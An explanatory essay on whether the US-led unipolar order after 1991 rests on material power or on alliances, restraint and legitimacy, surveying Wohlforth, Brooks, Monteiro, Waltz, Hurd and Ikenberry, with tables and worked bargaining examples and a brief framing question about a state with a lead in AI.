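# Material Power or Legitimacy: What Holds a Unipolar Order Together, and Which an AI Lead Would Supply

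## What is unipolar order, and what about the years after 1991 needs explaining?

A unipolar order is a set of international rules and institutions in a world where one state is far more powerful than any other. The United States became that state when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, although China has since closed much of the gap. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether the order lasted because of the size of the American lead or because of the alliances, rules and self-restraint through which the United States used it. The disagreement also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a state far ahead in AI would have a new kind of material lead, and it is unclear whether such a lead could hold an order together without other states' consent.

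Balance-of-power theory makes the years after 1991 puzzling. Because no world government protects states from one another, the theory goes, a very strong state endangers the rest even if its present leaders mean no harm. The others should therefore balance against it by building up their own arms or forming an alliance. European states did this against Napoleon's France and later against Germany. After 1991 some scholars expected it to happen again, among them Christopher Layne, who argued in 1993 that new great powers would arise. But no coalition of great powers formed against the United States, and the alliance on the American side did not break up. NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949 to deter the Soviet Union, outlasted it and grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 today.

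Not everyone accepts the puzzle in that form. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, note that some scholars did see balancing, in early or unusual forms. Stephen Walt, in the same journal issue, argued that the standard modern version of balance-of-power theory predicts no balancing when one state is this far ahead. A larger lead gives other states more reason to balance but also makes balancing harder.

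### The basic terms

Ikenberry and colleagues define a pole as a state that holds an especially large share of the resources states use to reach their ends, and that is strong in every category of those resources: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and institutional competence. A system is unipolar if only one state, called the unipole, meets both conditions. The second condition excludes Japan in the 1990s, despite its wealth, and Russia, despite its nuclear arsenal.

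Analysts have no agreed numerical threshold for calling a state a pole. They compare states and look for those that are clearly in a class of their own. Scholars largely agree that, by this test, there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. The labels never fit perfectly. During the Cold War, analysts argued about whether the Soviet Union had the full range of capabilities, but the period was still usually called "bipolar".

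Unipolarity describes how resources are distributed among states, while hegemony describes a political relationship in which one state leads and others largely follow. Ikenberry and colleagues insist on this distinction between power as resources and power as influence because counting ships and dollars cannot settle whether an order rests on force or on consent. Resources do not always bring influence. The United States refused to join the International Criminal Court, for example, and many of its closest allies set up the court anyway.

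Influence can even shrink as resources grow. During the Cold War, middle-ranked powers had a strong reason to defer to Washington because they needed protection from Moscow. Walt and Michael Mastanduno both argue that the Soviet collapse removed that reason. The United States thus lost one of its main sources of leverage over its friends as its share of the world's power rose.

Order means the settled rules, institutions and expectations by which states deal with one another. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), a standard work on the rise and fall of leading states, distinguishes the territorial map from the rules and standards of legitimacy that shape daily dealings between governments. Most of the argument about the American order concerns those rules and standards.

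"Stability" can mean that an order lasts (durability) or that it has few wars, especially between great powers (peacefulness). Much confusion comes from treating these as the same, since an order can have either without the other.

The peace after 1991 is a poor test of what held the order together. Ikenberry and colleagues concede that the absence of great-power war may be "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were at work and any of them might have been enough. These causes include nuclear deterrence, smaller gains from conquest, the spread of democracy, and changed attitudes to war. A scholar who credits the peace to American strength or restraint has to show that these other causes would not have produced it anyway.

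Durability is the better test, but it also needs care, because the lead and the rules can last for different lengths of time. Institutions may outlive the dominance of the state that built them, and a dominant state may abandon its own rules while it still leads.

### How large the lead was, and how large it is now

Ikenberry and colleagues took most of their measurements from 2006, when the United States produced 27.5% of world GDP and 46.1% of the combined GDP of seven major powers (itself, China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain). It also accounted for 46% of world military spending. No leading state in modern history had held so large an economic lead, except the United States just after the Second World War, when the war had temporarily depressed every other major economy.

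The lead was also cheap to maintain. The United States spent about 4% of its GDP on its military in 2006, compared with an average of nearly 10% between 1950 and 1970. Its 2004 spending on military research and development, probably the best indicator of the future quality of weapons, was more than six times that of Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. It was the only state that could send a major force outside its own region without another country's help.

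Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth revised their essay, *Unipolarity, state behavior, and systemic consequences*, as the opening chapter of a book. They put the US share in 2009 at 23.3% of world GDP and 43% of military spending, and still saw only one pole. The larger change came later, mostly from China's growth.

| Share of world total | United States, 2006 | China, 2006 | United States, latest | China, latest |
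|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 27.5% | 5.5% | about 25.5% (2026 estimate) | about 17% (2026 estimate) |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 22.5% (2005) | 9.7% (2005) | 14.6% (2025) | 19.6% (2025) |
| Military spending | 46% | 4% | 33% (2025) | 12% (2025) |

The middle row adjusts for differences in what a dollar buys in each country. On that measure China's economy is now clearly larger than America's, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). At market exchange rates the American economy is still about one and a half times the size of China's, down from five times in 2006. Local prices matter more when a country is paying soldiers and building ships at home, while market rates matter more when it is buying technology and influence abroad.

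The gap in military spending has narrowed too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), calculates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before. The 2006 figures give a ratio of nearly eleven to one, although SIPRI has revised its older data since then and the comparison is rough. SIPRI attributes the latest drop mainly to a cut in military aid to other countries, which it counts as the donor's spending, so the drop does not mean that American forces shrank to match.

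The claim that the world had a single pole was easy to defend in 2006. On these figures it is now debatable, and whether it holds depends partly on how strictly one reads the requirement of strength in every category.

### Three reasons to obey

If influence means getting others to comply, it matters why they comply. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons an actor might obey a rule. The actor may fear punishment from someone stronger (coercion), calculate that obeying will leave it better off (self-interest), or believe that the rule, or the body that made it, has a rightful claim to obedience (legitimacy).

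Coercion and self-interest are similar in that both rest on a calculation of consequences. Hurd distinguishes them by how the actor ends up. Coercion leaves it worse off than before, as when a state pays tribute to avoid invasion. Self-interest leaves it better off than any other available choice would, as when a state signs a trade agreement because its exports will rise.

Legitimacy works differently, because the rule becomes part of how the actor understands its own interests. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what actors believe, not on whether the rule is just, so one government can regard a rule as legitimate while another does not.

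In a classroom, one of the settings Hurd mentions, one pupil may keep quiet because the teacher hands out detentions, another because quiet lessons lead to better marks, and a third because they think teachers have a right to ask for quiet. The three look the same to an observer until something changes. If the teacher leaves the room, the first pupil starts talking. If marks stop counting, the second does too. The third stays quiet in both cases, at least for a while.

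Hurd's main international example is borders. If fear alone kept states inside their borders, frontiers would follow the balance of armed force. Some do, such as the line between Iran and Iraq, which shifted during the 1970s and 1980s as the relative strength of the two sides changed. But Canada could not hold its southern border against an American invasion however much it spent on defence, and much of Western Europe leaves frontiers it once fought over undefended. If only coercion protected borders, states would often disappear, and very few have. Self-interest might also explain why states respect borders, since conquest is expensive and trade is valuable. Hurd answers that self-interested governments would keep recalculating whether to respect their neighbours' borders, and that foreign ministries almost never do. Most take borders for granted, as one would expect if they regarded the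 rule as legitimate.

The argument is good but not conclusive. A government may skip a calculation because the answer is obvious, as when the United States doesn't need to study an invasion of Canada to know it would lose more than it gained. Hurd admits that no available method can strictly prove a motive, and that a high rate of compliance does not reveal one. He adds that scholars therefore have no more right to assume that actors comply out of fear or for gain than to assume that they comply out of a belief in legitimacy.

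### Two rival answers

One explanation is that the size of the American lead held the order together. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that no likely coalition could match American power, so states that disliked American leadership had no useful way to oppose it. If this is right, the order should last roughly as long as the lead does, and how the United States treats other countries should make little difference to whether the order survives.

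The other answer is how the United States used its lead. G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that it accepted limits on its own power (strategic restraint) and tied itself and others into institutions that are hard to leave (binding). Other states then had less to fear from American power and more to gain by staying close to it. On this view, the order could outlast the lead, but it could also break down while the lead was still large if the United States dropped the restraint.

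This second answer differs slightly from an appeal to legitimacy. A state might accept a restrained leader because the arrangement is safe and profitable, which is self-interest in Hurd's terms, or because it thinks the arrangement is right. The difference matters considerably in practice, because support based on profit should fade when the profits do, whereas belief should sustain support through some bad years.

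Ikenberry and Wohlforth, the leading advocates of the two answers, wrote the 2009 essay together with Mastanduno, so they share a set of definitions and figures. They disagree about causes, and this is hard to settle because the United States had both the material lead and the institutions for most of the period after 1991. Earlier decades help little, because it built NATO and the main economic institutions in the 1940s, when its economic lead was even greater. No other state in modern history has been a unipole, so there is no second case to compare.

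The two causes also reinforce each other. American wealth paid for the alliances, and the alliances add to American strength. SIPRI puts NATO's share of world military spending in 2025 at 55%, with the United States accounting for 33 percentage points and its allies for 22. A rival assessing the forces it might face has to include both American and allied forces, and the allied share can reasonably be classed as either material power or a result of restraint.

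Motive is also hard to infer from behaviour. An ally that hosted American troops and voted with Washington throughout the 1990s may have seen no alternative, valued the protection, or thought American leadership proper, and it would have behaved much the same in each case. Ikenberry and colleagues point out that a unipole can reassure other states and keep its lead at the same time, and when it does both, either material power or legitimacy could explain the result. If it alarms others while its lead shrinks, both explanations predict trouble. The useful evidence comes from periods when a unipole had either the lead or the trust of other states but not both, above all when the United States kept its lead but stopped reassuring them.

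The present partly resembles such a period. The historian Robert Kagan told Czin and Hass (2026), in *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, that the cohesion of the American alliance system had constrained China, and that the United States was now breaking up that system largely by choice. If he is right, the order is weakening faster than the lead. The lead is shrinking too, as the American share of world military spending fell by more than four percentage points in 2025 alone.

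## How could a material lead alone keep the order stable?

In the 1990s, most scholars who wrote about American primacy expected it to end soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), quotes the core of this argument at length before disputing it. Wohlforth's arguments for peace and for durability have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

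### The case for peace

Great powers have often fought over which of them would lead. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002) gives two examples from the twentieth century. Germany's challenge to British leadership led to the First World War, and the Soviet challenge to American leadership led to the Cold War. If one state is far ahead, rivalry for first place stops, because no other government can sensibly adopt a policy that requires beating the leader in a war or a long contest.

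A clear lead should also reduce miscalculation. Two states of similar strength may each believe they would win a war, and one of them must be wrong. A large and obvious gap makes that mistake less likely. Wohlforth argued that the same applies to quarrels between other states, because once the leader takes a side, both parties can tell who will prevail, and the side it opposes has good reason to settle. Because no state is trying to balance against the leader, the arms races and misread signals that used to come with balancing don't arise either.

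The leader has the means and the motive to manage security in the regions that matter most. An ally under American protection has less need to arm against its neighbour, so the neighbour has less to fear from it. Second-tier states mostly side with the leader as long as they have too much to lose by opposing it.

This part of the argument depends on the leader's policy as well as its resources. Wohlforth wrote that the leader's advantages matter only to the degree that it is engaged abroad, and a very strong country can choose not to be. He also said that the argument is weaker for conflicts between a second-tier power and a weaker state that lacks close ties to the leader. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was such a conflict, since Ukraine had no alliance with the United States.

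### The case for durability

Wohlforth's argument that the American lead would last depends on other states not combining against it. Part of the reason they would not is the breadth of the lead. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that earlier leading states were either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers, never both. Britain after the defeat of Napoleon had the strongest navy and the most trade, but France and Russia both outspent it and had larger armies. By the early 1870s the American economy was as big as the British one. The United States of the late 1940s led in wealth, ships and aircraft, but the Soviet Union was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia. In each case a rival could offset the leader's strength with a different strength of its own, which no rival of the United States could do after 1991.

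Several states together might have done better, but they would have had to coordinate. Each would have benefited from a check on American power whether or not it contributed, so each had a reason to leave the effort to the others. They would also have had to agree on a strategy and a leader. NATO overcame these problems during the Cold War because the United States could lead it and make up for members that contributed little, and because its opponent was formidable mainly on land. A coalition against the United States would have had neither advantage. The European Union's combined economy was larger than America's in 2006, but all 27 of its members had to agree to any decision on defence.

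Geography also made it harder to balance against the United States, which has an ocean on either side and weak, friendly neighbours to the north and south, while the most likely challengers (China, Russia, Japan and Germany) are all near other strong states. If Japan had tripled its navy in 2002 to offset the American fleet, it would have alarmed China and South Korea long before it worried the United States. Those neighbours would have armed in response or moved closer to the United States. Napoleon's France and the Soviet Union, by contrast, were in the middle of the states they threatened, and both specialised in taking territory, the ability most likely to scare others into an alliance.

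Past coalitions formed to stop a rising state from overturning the existing order. After 1991 the existing order was American dominance, and several of the countries a coalition would have needed were American allies that benefited from it. Brooks and Wohlforth know of no case in which lesser powers united to topple an established leader. But by their own account there are few comparable cases, since no modern state had ever been as far ahead as the United States.

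### The threshold

In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) generalize from these obstacles. They argue that once the leader's advantage passes a threshold, each further increase makes resistance less likely. Below that threshold, they accept the usual assumption of balance-of-power theorists that resistance grows with the leader's strength.

They don't put the idea in symbols, but an inequality makes it easier to follow. A state gains from balancing if

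p × B > C

where p is the chance that the effort succeeds, B is the value of checking the leader, and C is the cost of trying. As the lead grows, B rises, because a stronger leader is more dangerous. But p falls and C rises. Take some invented numbers. Against a moderate lead, p might be 0.5, B 10 and C 3, so the expected gain of 5 exceeds the cost and the state balances. Against an overwhelming lead, B might double to 20 while p drops to 0.1 and C climbs to 6. The expected gain is now only 2, and the state gives up, although it has twice as much to fear.

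A government that builds forces to check the United States has less money for everything else. Most governments worry more about the country next door than about the global distribution of power, and the forces that might check the United States are often poorly suited to a local dispute. Brooks and Wohlforth add that copying a leader's military methods is slow even for a rich state. Armies, arms industries and ministries take decades to build, and many potential rivals had built theirs expecting to work with Washington.

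The United States could also have spent much more on defence. In the mid-2000s it spent little more than half its Cold War average of 7.5% of GDP, and by 2014 the share had dropped to 3.5%. If another state had started to catch up, the United States could have nearly doubled its spending without exceeding that average.

The weakness of the threshold argument is that Brooks and Wohlforth gave no number for the threshold. They took the conduct of the other great powers as evidence that the American lead had already passed it. The American share of great-power military spending had risen from 47% in 1991 to 66% in 2006, and nobody had seriously tried to reverse it. Among the same seven countries, the American share was down to about 54% by 2014. Brooks and Wohlforth conceded in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016) that their definition of a unipolar system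 had never specified how far a lead must shrink before the word "unipolar" no longer reasonably applies. The threshold argument has the same gap. It can explain why states did not balance in 2006, but it doesn't give the ratio at which they would begin.

### What else might restrain the leader

A state that faces no opposing coalition might still meet other limits. *World Out of Balance* examines four that scholars had proposed: counterbalancing, economic dependence, reputation in international institutions, and legitimacy. The book grew out of a paper, begun in 2003, that was meant to show how the international system punishes a state that acts unilaterally. Its authors, both critics of the Bush administration's foreign policy, abandoned the paper when they found that the theories did not support that conclusion.

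They sort constraints by how easily a state can escape them. A structural constraint applies whatever the state does. A conditional one, strong or weak, applies only if the state adopts certain policies. An inoperative one is so unlikely or so slight that the state can ignore it.

For the reasons already given, they think counterbalancing does not operate. They also argue that most of what other scholars call soft balancing has more ordinary explanations.

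A country deeply involved in world trade may be exposed to pressure from its partners, but Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the American economy was so large that other countries needed access to it more than it needed access to any of them. China's leaders, for example, knew that their growth relied on open world markets and that a broad challenge to American security policy could put that growth at risk. This argument was sound when China's economy was a fifth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but it is weaker now that the fraction is about two thirds.

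Institutionalists, who study how states gain from cooperating under common rules, argue that if the United States breaks the rules on the use of force, other states will conclude that it is unreliable and cooperate less on matters it cares about, such as trade. This argument works only if a state's conduct in one field affects its reputation in all the others. Brooks and Wohlforth find that assumption implausible and poorly supported. A trade ministry can judge whether Washington will honour a tariff agreement by looking at how it treated earlier ones. On this view, a government can ignore the United Nations over a war and still find partners for a trade deal. This reply is weaker, however, if a government breaks its word in many fields at once.

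Legitimacy is the only one of the four that they leave standing, and they rate it as conditional and weak.

A dominant state may still fail to get what it wants, and acting alone may still be unwise. Brooks and Wohlforth find no general penalty for unilateralism, so they say analysts should judge a unilateral policy by its substance. They also think the constraints that matter are more likely to lie outside the international system, for instance in domestic politics. If they are right, an order that rests on material power could survive a good deal of bad behaviour by its leader.

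### War against weaker states

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that a world with one great power cannot have a great-power war, and that no state competes with the leader for first place. He objects that this covers only a small part of what people mean by peace. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years between 1989, when he says the Cold War ended, and 2011. It fought over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001, and in Iraq from 2003 to 2010. Those two decades made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the time the country had spent at war.

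To compare different systems, Monteiro uses the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset on armed conflict. He counts every year of each great power's existence as one "great-power year" and works out how many of these were years of war.

| | Several poles, 1816–1945 | Two poles, 1946–1989 | One pole, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
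| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The first two columns average the most active great power with others that fought less, while the last column contains only the United States. Korea and Vietnam account for nearly all of the 14 war years in the middle column, so the United States was at war for roughly 30% of the Cold War. The rise to 59% is still large, but the war in Afghanistan covers 11 of the 13 war years after 1990. Four wars are too few to establish a pattern, and Monteiro himself says the period is too short to test his theory.

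Monteiro argues that in a world with several great powers, a small state in a quarrel with one of them can look to another for protection. The quarrel may then become a confrontation between great powers, which is dangerous but gives both a reason for caution. If there is only one great power, the small state has no protector, so it can either give in or try to defend itself, for instance by seeking nuclear weapons. He puts every nuclear-armed state in a separate class, because each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in a defensive war even against the leader.

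A leader that only wants to keep things as they are, a strategy Monteiro calls defensive dominance, can still end up at war. Small states cannot be sure that a leader with so few limits on its conduct will stay content, so some of them arm. Others make minor changes to the status quo because they don't know how much the leader will tolerate. The leader opposes both kinds of behaviour, and some of these disputes end in fighting. If the leader tries to change the status quo in its own favour (offensive dominance), it ends up at war with weak states that resist. If it disengages, it stays out of the fighting, but other states, including major ones, can go to war with each other. Monteiro thinks that between late 2001 and 2005 American strategy was offensive in the Middle East, defensive in Europe and East Asia, and largely disengaged in Africa.

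Wohlforth (2012) reviewed Monteiro's article and conceded two points. His original theory had not allowed for the leader's choice of whether to stay engaged, and it had dealt only with conflict among major powers. But he rejected the claim that unipolarity is unusually violent. He argued that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, the risk that any given state is at war or the share of output spent on armies. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars after 1990 came from the long fights against insurgents there, and he doubted that a theory about small states without protectors could explain them.

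He also questioned whether small states are safer when there are more great powers. Reliable protectors are scarce in any system, and alliances can spread or prolong a war as well as prevent one. Many scholars think American and Soviet support for opposite sides made regional wars far deadlier during the Cold War.

The two disagree partly because Monteiro measures how often the leader fights and Wohlforth measures how much war the world has, so both can be right. Wohlforth's figures don't show that unipolarity produced the calm, since nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy may have done as much. Monteiro's mechanism seems to hold however war years are counted, because it rests on the incentive for a weak and isolated state to seek its own deterrent. Wohlforth accepts that the two wars against Iraq appear to fit this mechanism.

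### How long a lead can last

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave balance-of-power theory its standard modern form, expected the unipolar period to be brief, and in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) he called unipolarity the least durable of all arrangements. He thought that dominant states exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that a leader cannot reassure weaker states by behaving well, because they will still worry about how it will behave later. The second point, if correct, is as much a problem for scholars who credit American restraint with keeping the order stable as for Wohlforth.

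Waltz attributed the delay in forming a new balance to the Cold War having left only one great power, whereas earlier great wars had left several that could balance one another. He noted that Wohlforth also expected a balance to return eventually, so on durability they differed mainly over timing. Waltz insisted that his theory could not predict when a balance would return, which makes his forecast hard to disprove.

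Christopher Layne (1997) expected the change to come sooner, and wrote that the American strategy of preponderance would "fairly soon" fail the tests a grand strategy has to pass. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he suggested that historians might come to see the war as the start of serious balancing. In 2006 he published an article on the coming end of America's "unipolar moment". No opposing alliance of great powers had formed by then.

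Waltz named four candidates for great-power status: China, Japan, a European Union that might act as one or follow Germany, and, much later, Russia. He was right about China, which he expected to keep growing at 7 to 9% a year for at least another decade. Japan has so far not become a great power, although he called its reluctance to arm like one an anomaly that could not easily last.

China's rise poses a problem for both Waltz and Wohlforth. Waltz correctly predicted that a new great power would emerge in Asia, but his reasons only partly explain it. China grew rich largely by trading inside the US-led economic order, not by setting out to check American power, and it would probably have wanted to grow under any distribution of power. Its military build-up looks more like balancing. The problem for Wohlforth is that unequal growth can erode a lead even if no coalition ever challenges it.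 China, with 1.4 billion people, is catching up on its own, so the obstacles to forming an alliance do not hold it back.

In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth defended their position by replacing the choice between "unipolar" and "multipolar" with a scheme they write as 1+Y+X. The 1 is the superpower, Y is any great power with a realistic chance of becoming one, and X is the ordinary great powers. China, they said, had moved from X to Y. They thought it would be slow to become a superpower because, unlike earlier rising powers, it was far behind the leading state in technology. The military gap was also wider than in the past, and modern weapons are much harder to make and use than those of 1914 or 1940.

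They point out that a rival can match a country's yearly military budget long before it matches the ships, satellites, bases and trained crews that the country has built up over decades. When they counted aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, military satellites, heavy transport aircraft and similar equipment, they found that the American lead over China was larger than the gap between the two countries' 2014 budgets ($610 billion against $216 billion). They also recorded that Chinese spending on all research and development rose from $25 billion in 2000 to more than $200 billion in 2011, while American spending rose from $260 billion to $425 billion.

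Brooks and Wohlforth renewed their case in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023). They allowed that American power seemed much diminished after two failed wars, a financial crisis and years of political division, but held that the world still had only one pole. Joshua Shifrinson replied in the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that their own indicators supported the opposite conclusion and that unipolarity was "an artifact of the past". He also argued that a challenger needs enough adequate equipment rather than the best, so an American technological edge might not decide a war with China. China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and has since become a major producer of chips.

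Part of this disagreement is over definitions. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more limited American role, defines a great power in its explainer *Grand strategy* as any state in the top rank of military powers, and it includes the United States, China and Russia. Brooks and Wohlforth reserve the top rank for states that can act across the whole world, and they find that only the United States qualifies.

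Wohlforth's original argument depends less on whether China is called a second pole than on whether it could now pursue a policy that requires it to prevail over the United States in a long contest. China probably could not do this worldwide. Whether it could do so close to its own coast is much less certain, and even in 2008 Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that other powers could contest American forces near their homelands. Near China, the United States has the disadvantage of having to send and supply its forces across the Pacific. A clear lead is supposed to end rivalry and leave little doubt about who would win, but these benefits are likely to fail first in East Asia, well before anyone agrees that the world has a second pole.

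### What has to be true

The material account works only under certain conditions, and the United States of the 1990s happened to meet them all.

A material lead prevents rivalry and miscalculation by affecting what other governments believe, so they have to see it and roughly agree on its size. A secret or untested advantage would do little to keep the peace, because a rival that underrated it might go to war before learning how large it was.

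The lead has to be broad. A state that leads in only one kind of power encourages others to counter it with another, as the Soviet Union countered American wealth and sea power with its army.

A material lead has to be hard to erode to keep the order stable on its own. If rivals can copy or buy the source of the advantage within a few years, they have more reason to wait and catch up than to accept second place. The American lead was hard to erode because it had built up over decades and because few countries are both large and rich. China's growth shows that even such a lead does not last forever.

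Other states also have to be able to live with the leader. That depends partly on geography and weapons, since a strong state is less frightening across an ocean, and states with nuclear weapons are harder to coerce. The rest depends on the leader's conduct. States put up with American primacy more easily because the United States wasn't trying to annex them, stayed involved in their regions, and formed alliances that benefited many of them. Wohlforth's theory takes most of this conduct as given, but a government can change it in a single term.

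## How could alliances, rules and restraint keep the order stable?

Ikenberry tries to explain why a dominant state would restrain itself and why other states would trust it to keep doing so. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he used strategic restraint and binding to explain why American alliances had not decayed when the Soviet threat disappeared. *After Victory* expanded this into a theory of how the winners of major wars build order.

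### Dominate, abandon or bargain

A major war destroys the old rules and gives the strongest winner what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can dominate, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states and go home. Or it can bargain, accepting limits on its power and giving weaker states a voice in how it uses that power, in return for their acceptance of its leadership.

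Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and the fear of abandonment was greater in Western Europe in the 1940s. When George Marshall, the American secretary of state, proposed aid for Europe in June 1947, Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, welcomed the money, but his first thought, according to the British diplomat Oliver Franks, was that the Americans would not retreat as they had after the First World War. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, uses this episode to argue that European governments did much to draw the United States in.

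Ikenberry compares the bargain to a constitution. Under a constitution, a party that wins an election cannot use the army or the tax office to destroy its opponents, so the losers can accept defeat and prepare for the next vote. International institutions can do something similar, though less reliably, if they stop a strong state from making a temporary advantage permanent. He calls this limiting the "returns to power".

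A state has reason to balance against the leader when the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost (p × B > C). Wohlforth's argument depends on a low chance of success and a high cost. Ikenberry argues that restraint lowers the benefit, because a state gains little by checking a leader it does not fear.

### What each side gains

Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, gives two reasons why a leader would limit itself. First, ruling by threats and rewards takes a lot of resources, and a leader can use far fewer if others follow the rules willingly. Second, a leader may expect its power to decline. If the rules it writes at its peak are hard to change, they can keep serving it afterwards, which Ikenberry calls "locking in" a favourable order.

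The lock-in motive depends on the leader believing that its advantage is temporary and that institutions can outlast the power that created them. There is some evidence that American officials thought this way. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1948 that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3% of its people, and that its task was to devise relationships that would let it keep this advantage. But wanting to preserve a lead doesn't show that he expected to lose it.

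Ikenberry thinks weaker states will seldom put off an agreement until they are stronger and can get better terms. A country rebuilding after a war needs help now, and without agreed rules it has to bargain when it is weakest. Limits on the leader also let such a country spend less on guarding against domination or abandonment.

### An illustration of the bargain

Ikenberry gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the exchange works. Suppose cooperation between the leader and the other states yields 100 a year. Without agreed rules, they lose 20 of this to resistance and hedging, which leaves 80 to divide. The leader can take 70% of that now, but it expects to weaken and be able to take only 40% later. The example covers one year now and one year later.

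| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed rules: leader | 56 | 32 | 88 |
| No agreed rules: others | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Binding equal split: leader | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Binding equal split: others | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under the equal split the leader gives up 6 now to gain 18 later. The others gain 26 now and 2 later.

An equal split would work, but so would any deal that gives the leader between 44% and 64%. Let s be the leader's share of the full 100 in both years. The leader receives 200s and accepts if this is at least the 88 it would get without rules, so s must be at least 0.44. The others receive 200(1 − s) and accept if this is at least the 72 they would get without rules, so s can be at most 0.64.

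The range of splits acceptable to both sides exists only because the rules save 20 a year. If there were no waste, the leader would get 110 without a deal and the others 90, so the only split both would accept is 55%, which would leave neither better off. The leader's expected decline affects where the range lies. A leader that expected to go on taking 70%, as a state far ahead in AI might, would get 112 without a deal and would insist on at least 56%. Ikenberry says that a leader that expects to stay on top has no incentive to conserve power. In this example, such a leader does lose the incentive to lock in a future share, but the rules still save on enforcement, so a bargain is still possible, though a harsher one for the others.

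How much the leader can demand also depends on how impatient the others are. If they were desperate enough to count only the first year, they would accept anything above 24%, and the leader could ask for up to 76%.

The example also shows why a promise is not enough. Suppose each side looks only at the current year. In the first year, the leader could take 56 by ignoring the rules, so it is tempted to break any deal that gives it less than 56%. In the later year, the others could get 48 on their own, so they are tempted to leave if the leader's share is above 52%. No fixed share removes both temptations, so either breaking the agreement has to carry a penalty or both sides have to care enough about the future.

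### How a leader makes its restraint believable

States usually form alliances to combine their strength against an enemy. The historian Paul Schroeder found that many alliances were also meant to give each member some control over its partners' actions. NATO served both purposes. In the 1950s Western governments wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe, but they worried about a German army under purely national command. They put the new forces inside an integrated NATO structure, kept legal limits on West German sovereignty, and relied on a lasting American commitment to make the arrangement safe. This was binding in Ikenberry's sense. It reassured France about Germany and made it harder for the United States to leave suddenly.

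The ties were unequal. Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as it could.

The openness of American politics also reassures other governments. Congress, government agencies, political parties and the press all help shape policy, so foreign governments can often see a change coming and lobby many people before it happens. Ikenberry cites a trade dispute in which the Clinton administration pressed Japan from July 1993 to accept numerical targets for imports, and later threatened sanctions. Japan largely resisted in 1994 and 1995, with some help from European protests, although its economy was in a slump and American relative power was growing. Ikenberry also credits the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules gave Japan a way to challenge sanctions. But the WTO opened only in January 1995, so it had at most an indirect part in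 Japan's resistance in 1994. A dispute over imports is also weak evidence of how the United States would behave if it thought its security was at stake.

Institutions also become harder to leave as they age. Members would have to build a replacement from nothing, while officials already know how to work with the old institution and other organisations have formed around it. Ikenberry compares this to a dominant computer operating system, which people keep because their programs run on it, not out of loyalty to the company. Similarly, more firms and ministries came to depend on the American order each decade. By 2002 he thought only a major war or a global economic collapse was likely to lead to its replacement.

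This argument better explains why no rival order appeared than why the existing one should keep working. A business that depends on open trade has a reason to defend the rules, but it may not be able to stop a president from ignoring them.

*After Victory* tests the theory on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The theory predicts that binding will go furthest when the winner has the largest lead and the states involved are democracies, whose commitments are more credible. In 1815 Britain was less dominant than the United States would later be, and it was dealing with rulers such as Tsar Alexander I, whose foreign policy was highly personal. A proposed general guarantee of security failed. In 1945 the American lead was enormous, the main Western partners were democracies or soon would be, and binding went much further.

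The United States also made concessions after 1945. It accepted a more managed system of trade than it had first proposed, because Britain and other European countries feared another depression. But it also used a 1946 loan to press Britain into making its currency convertible.

The settlement of 1919 fits Ikenberry's theory less well. The Western winners were democracies and an agreement was within reach, yet the effort failed. Ikenberry blames President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, the poor use of American power and missed opportunities. He may be right, but the theory is not well tested, because it has only three cases and one of them needs a special explanation.

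### German unification and NATO after 1991

East and West Germany united in October 1990, and the enlarged country stayed in NATO. The Soviet Union accepted this with little resistance, although it strengthened both a former enemy and the opposing alliance. Neorealists, who follow Waltz in explaining state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power, would expect a weakening state to fear such a change. In Ikenberry's theory, Soviet leaders could fear a Germany inside NATO less than one acting alone, and could expect Western institutions to make it harder for rivals to exploit Soviet weakness. He argues they therefore agreed sooner, and on terms better for the West, than they otherwise would have.

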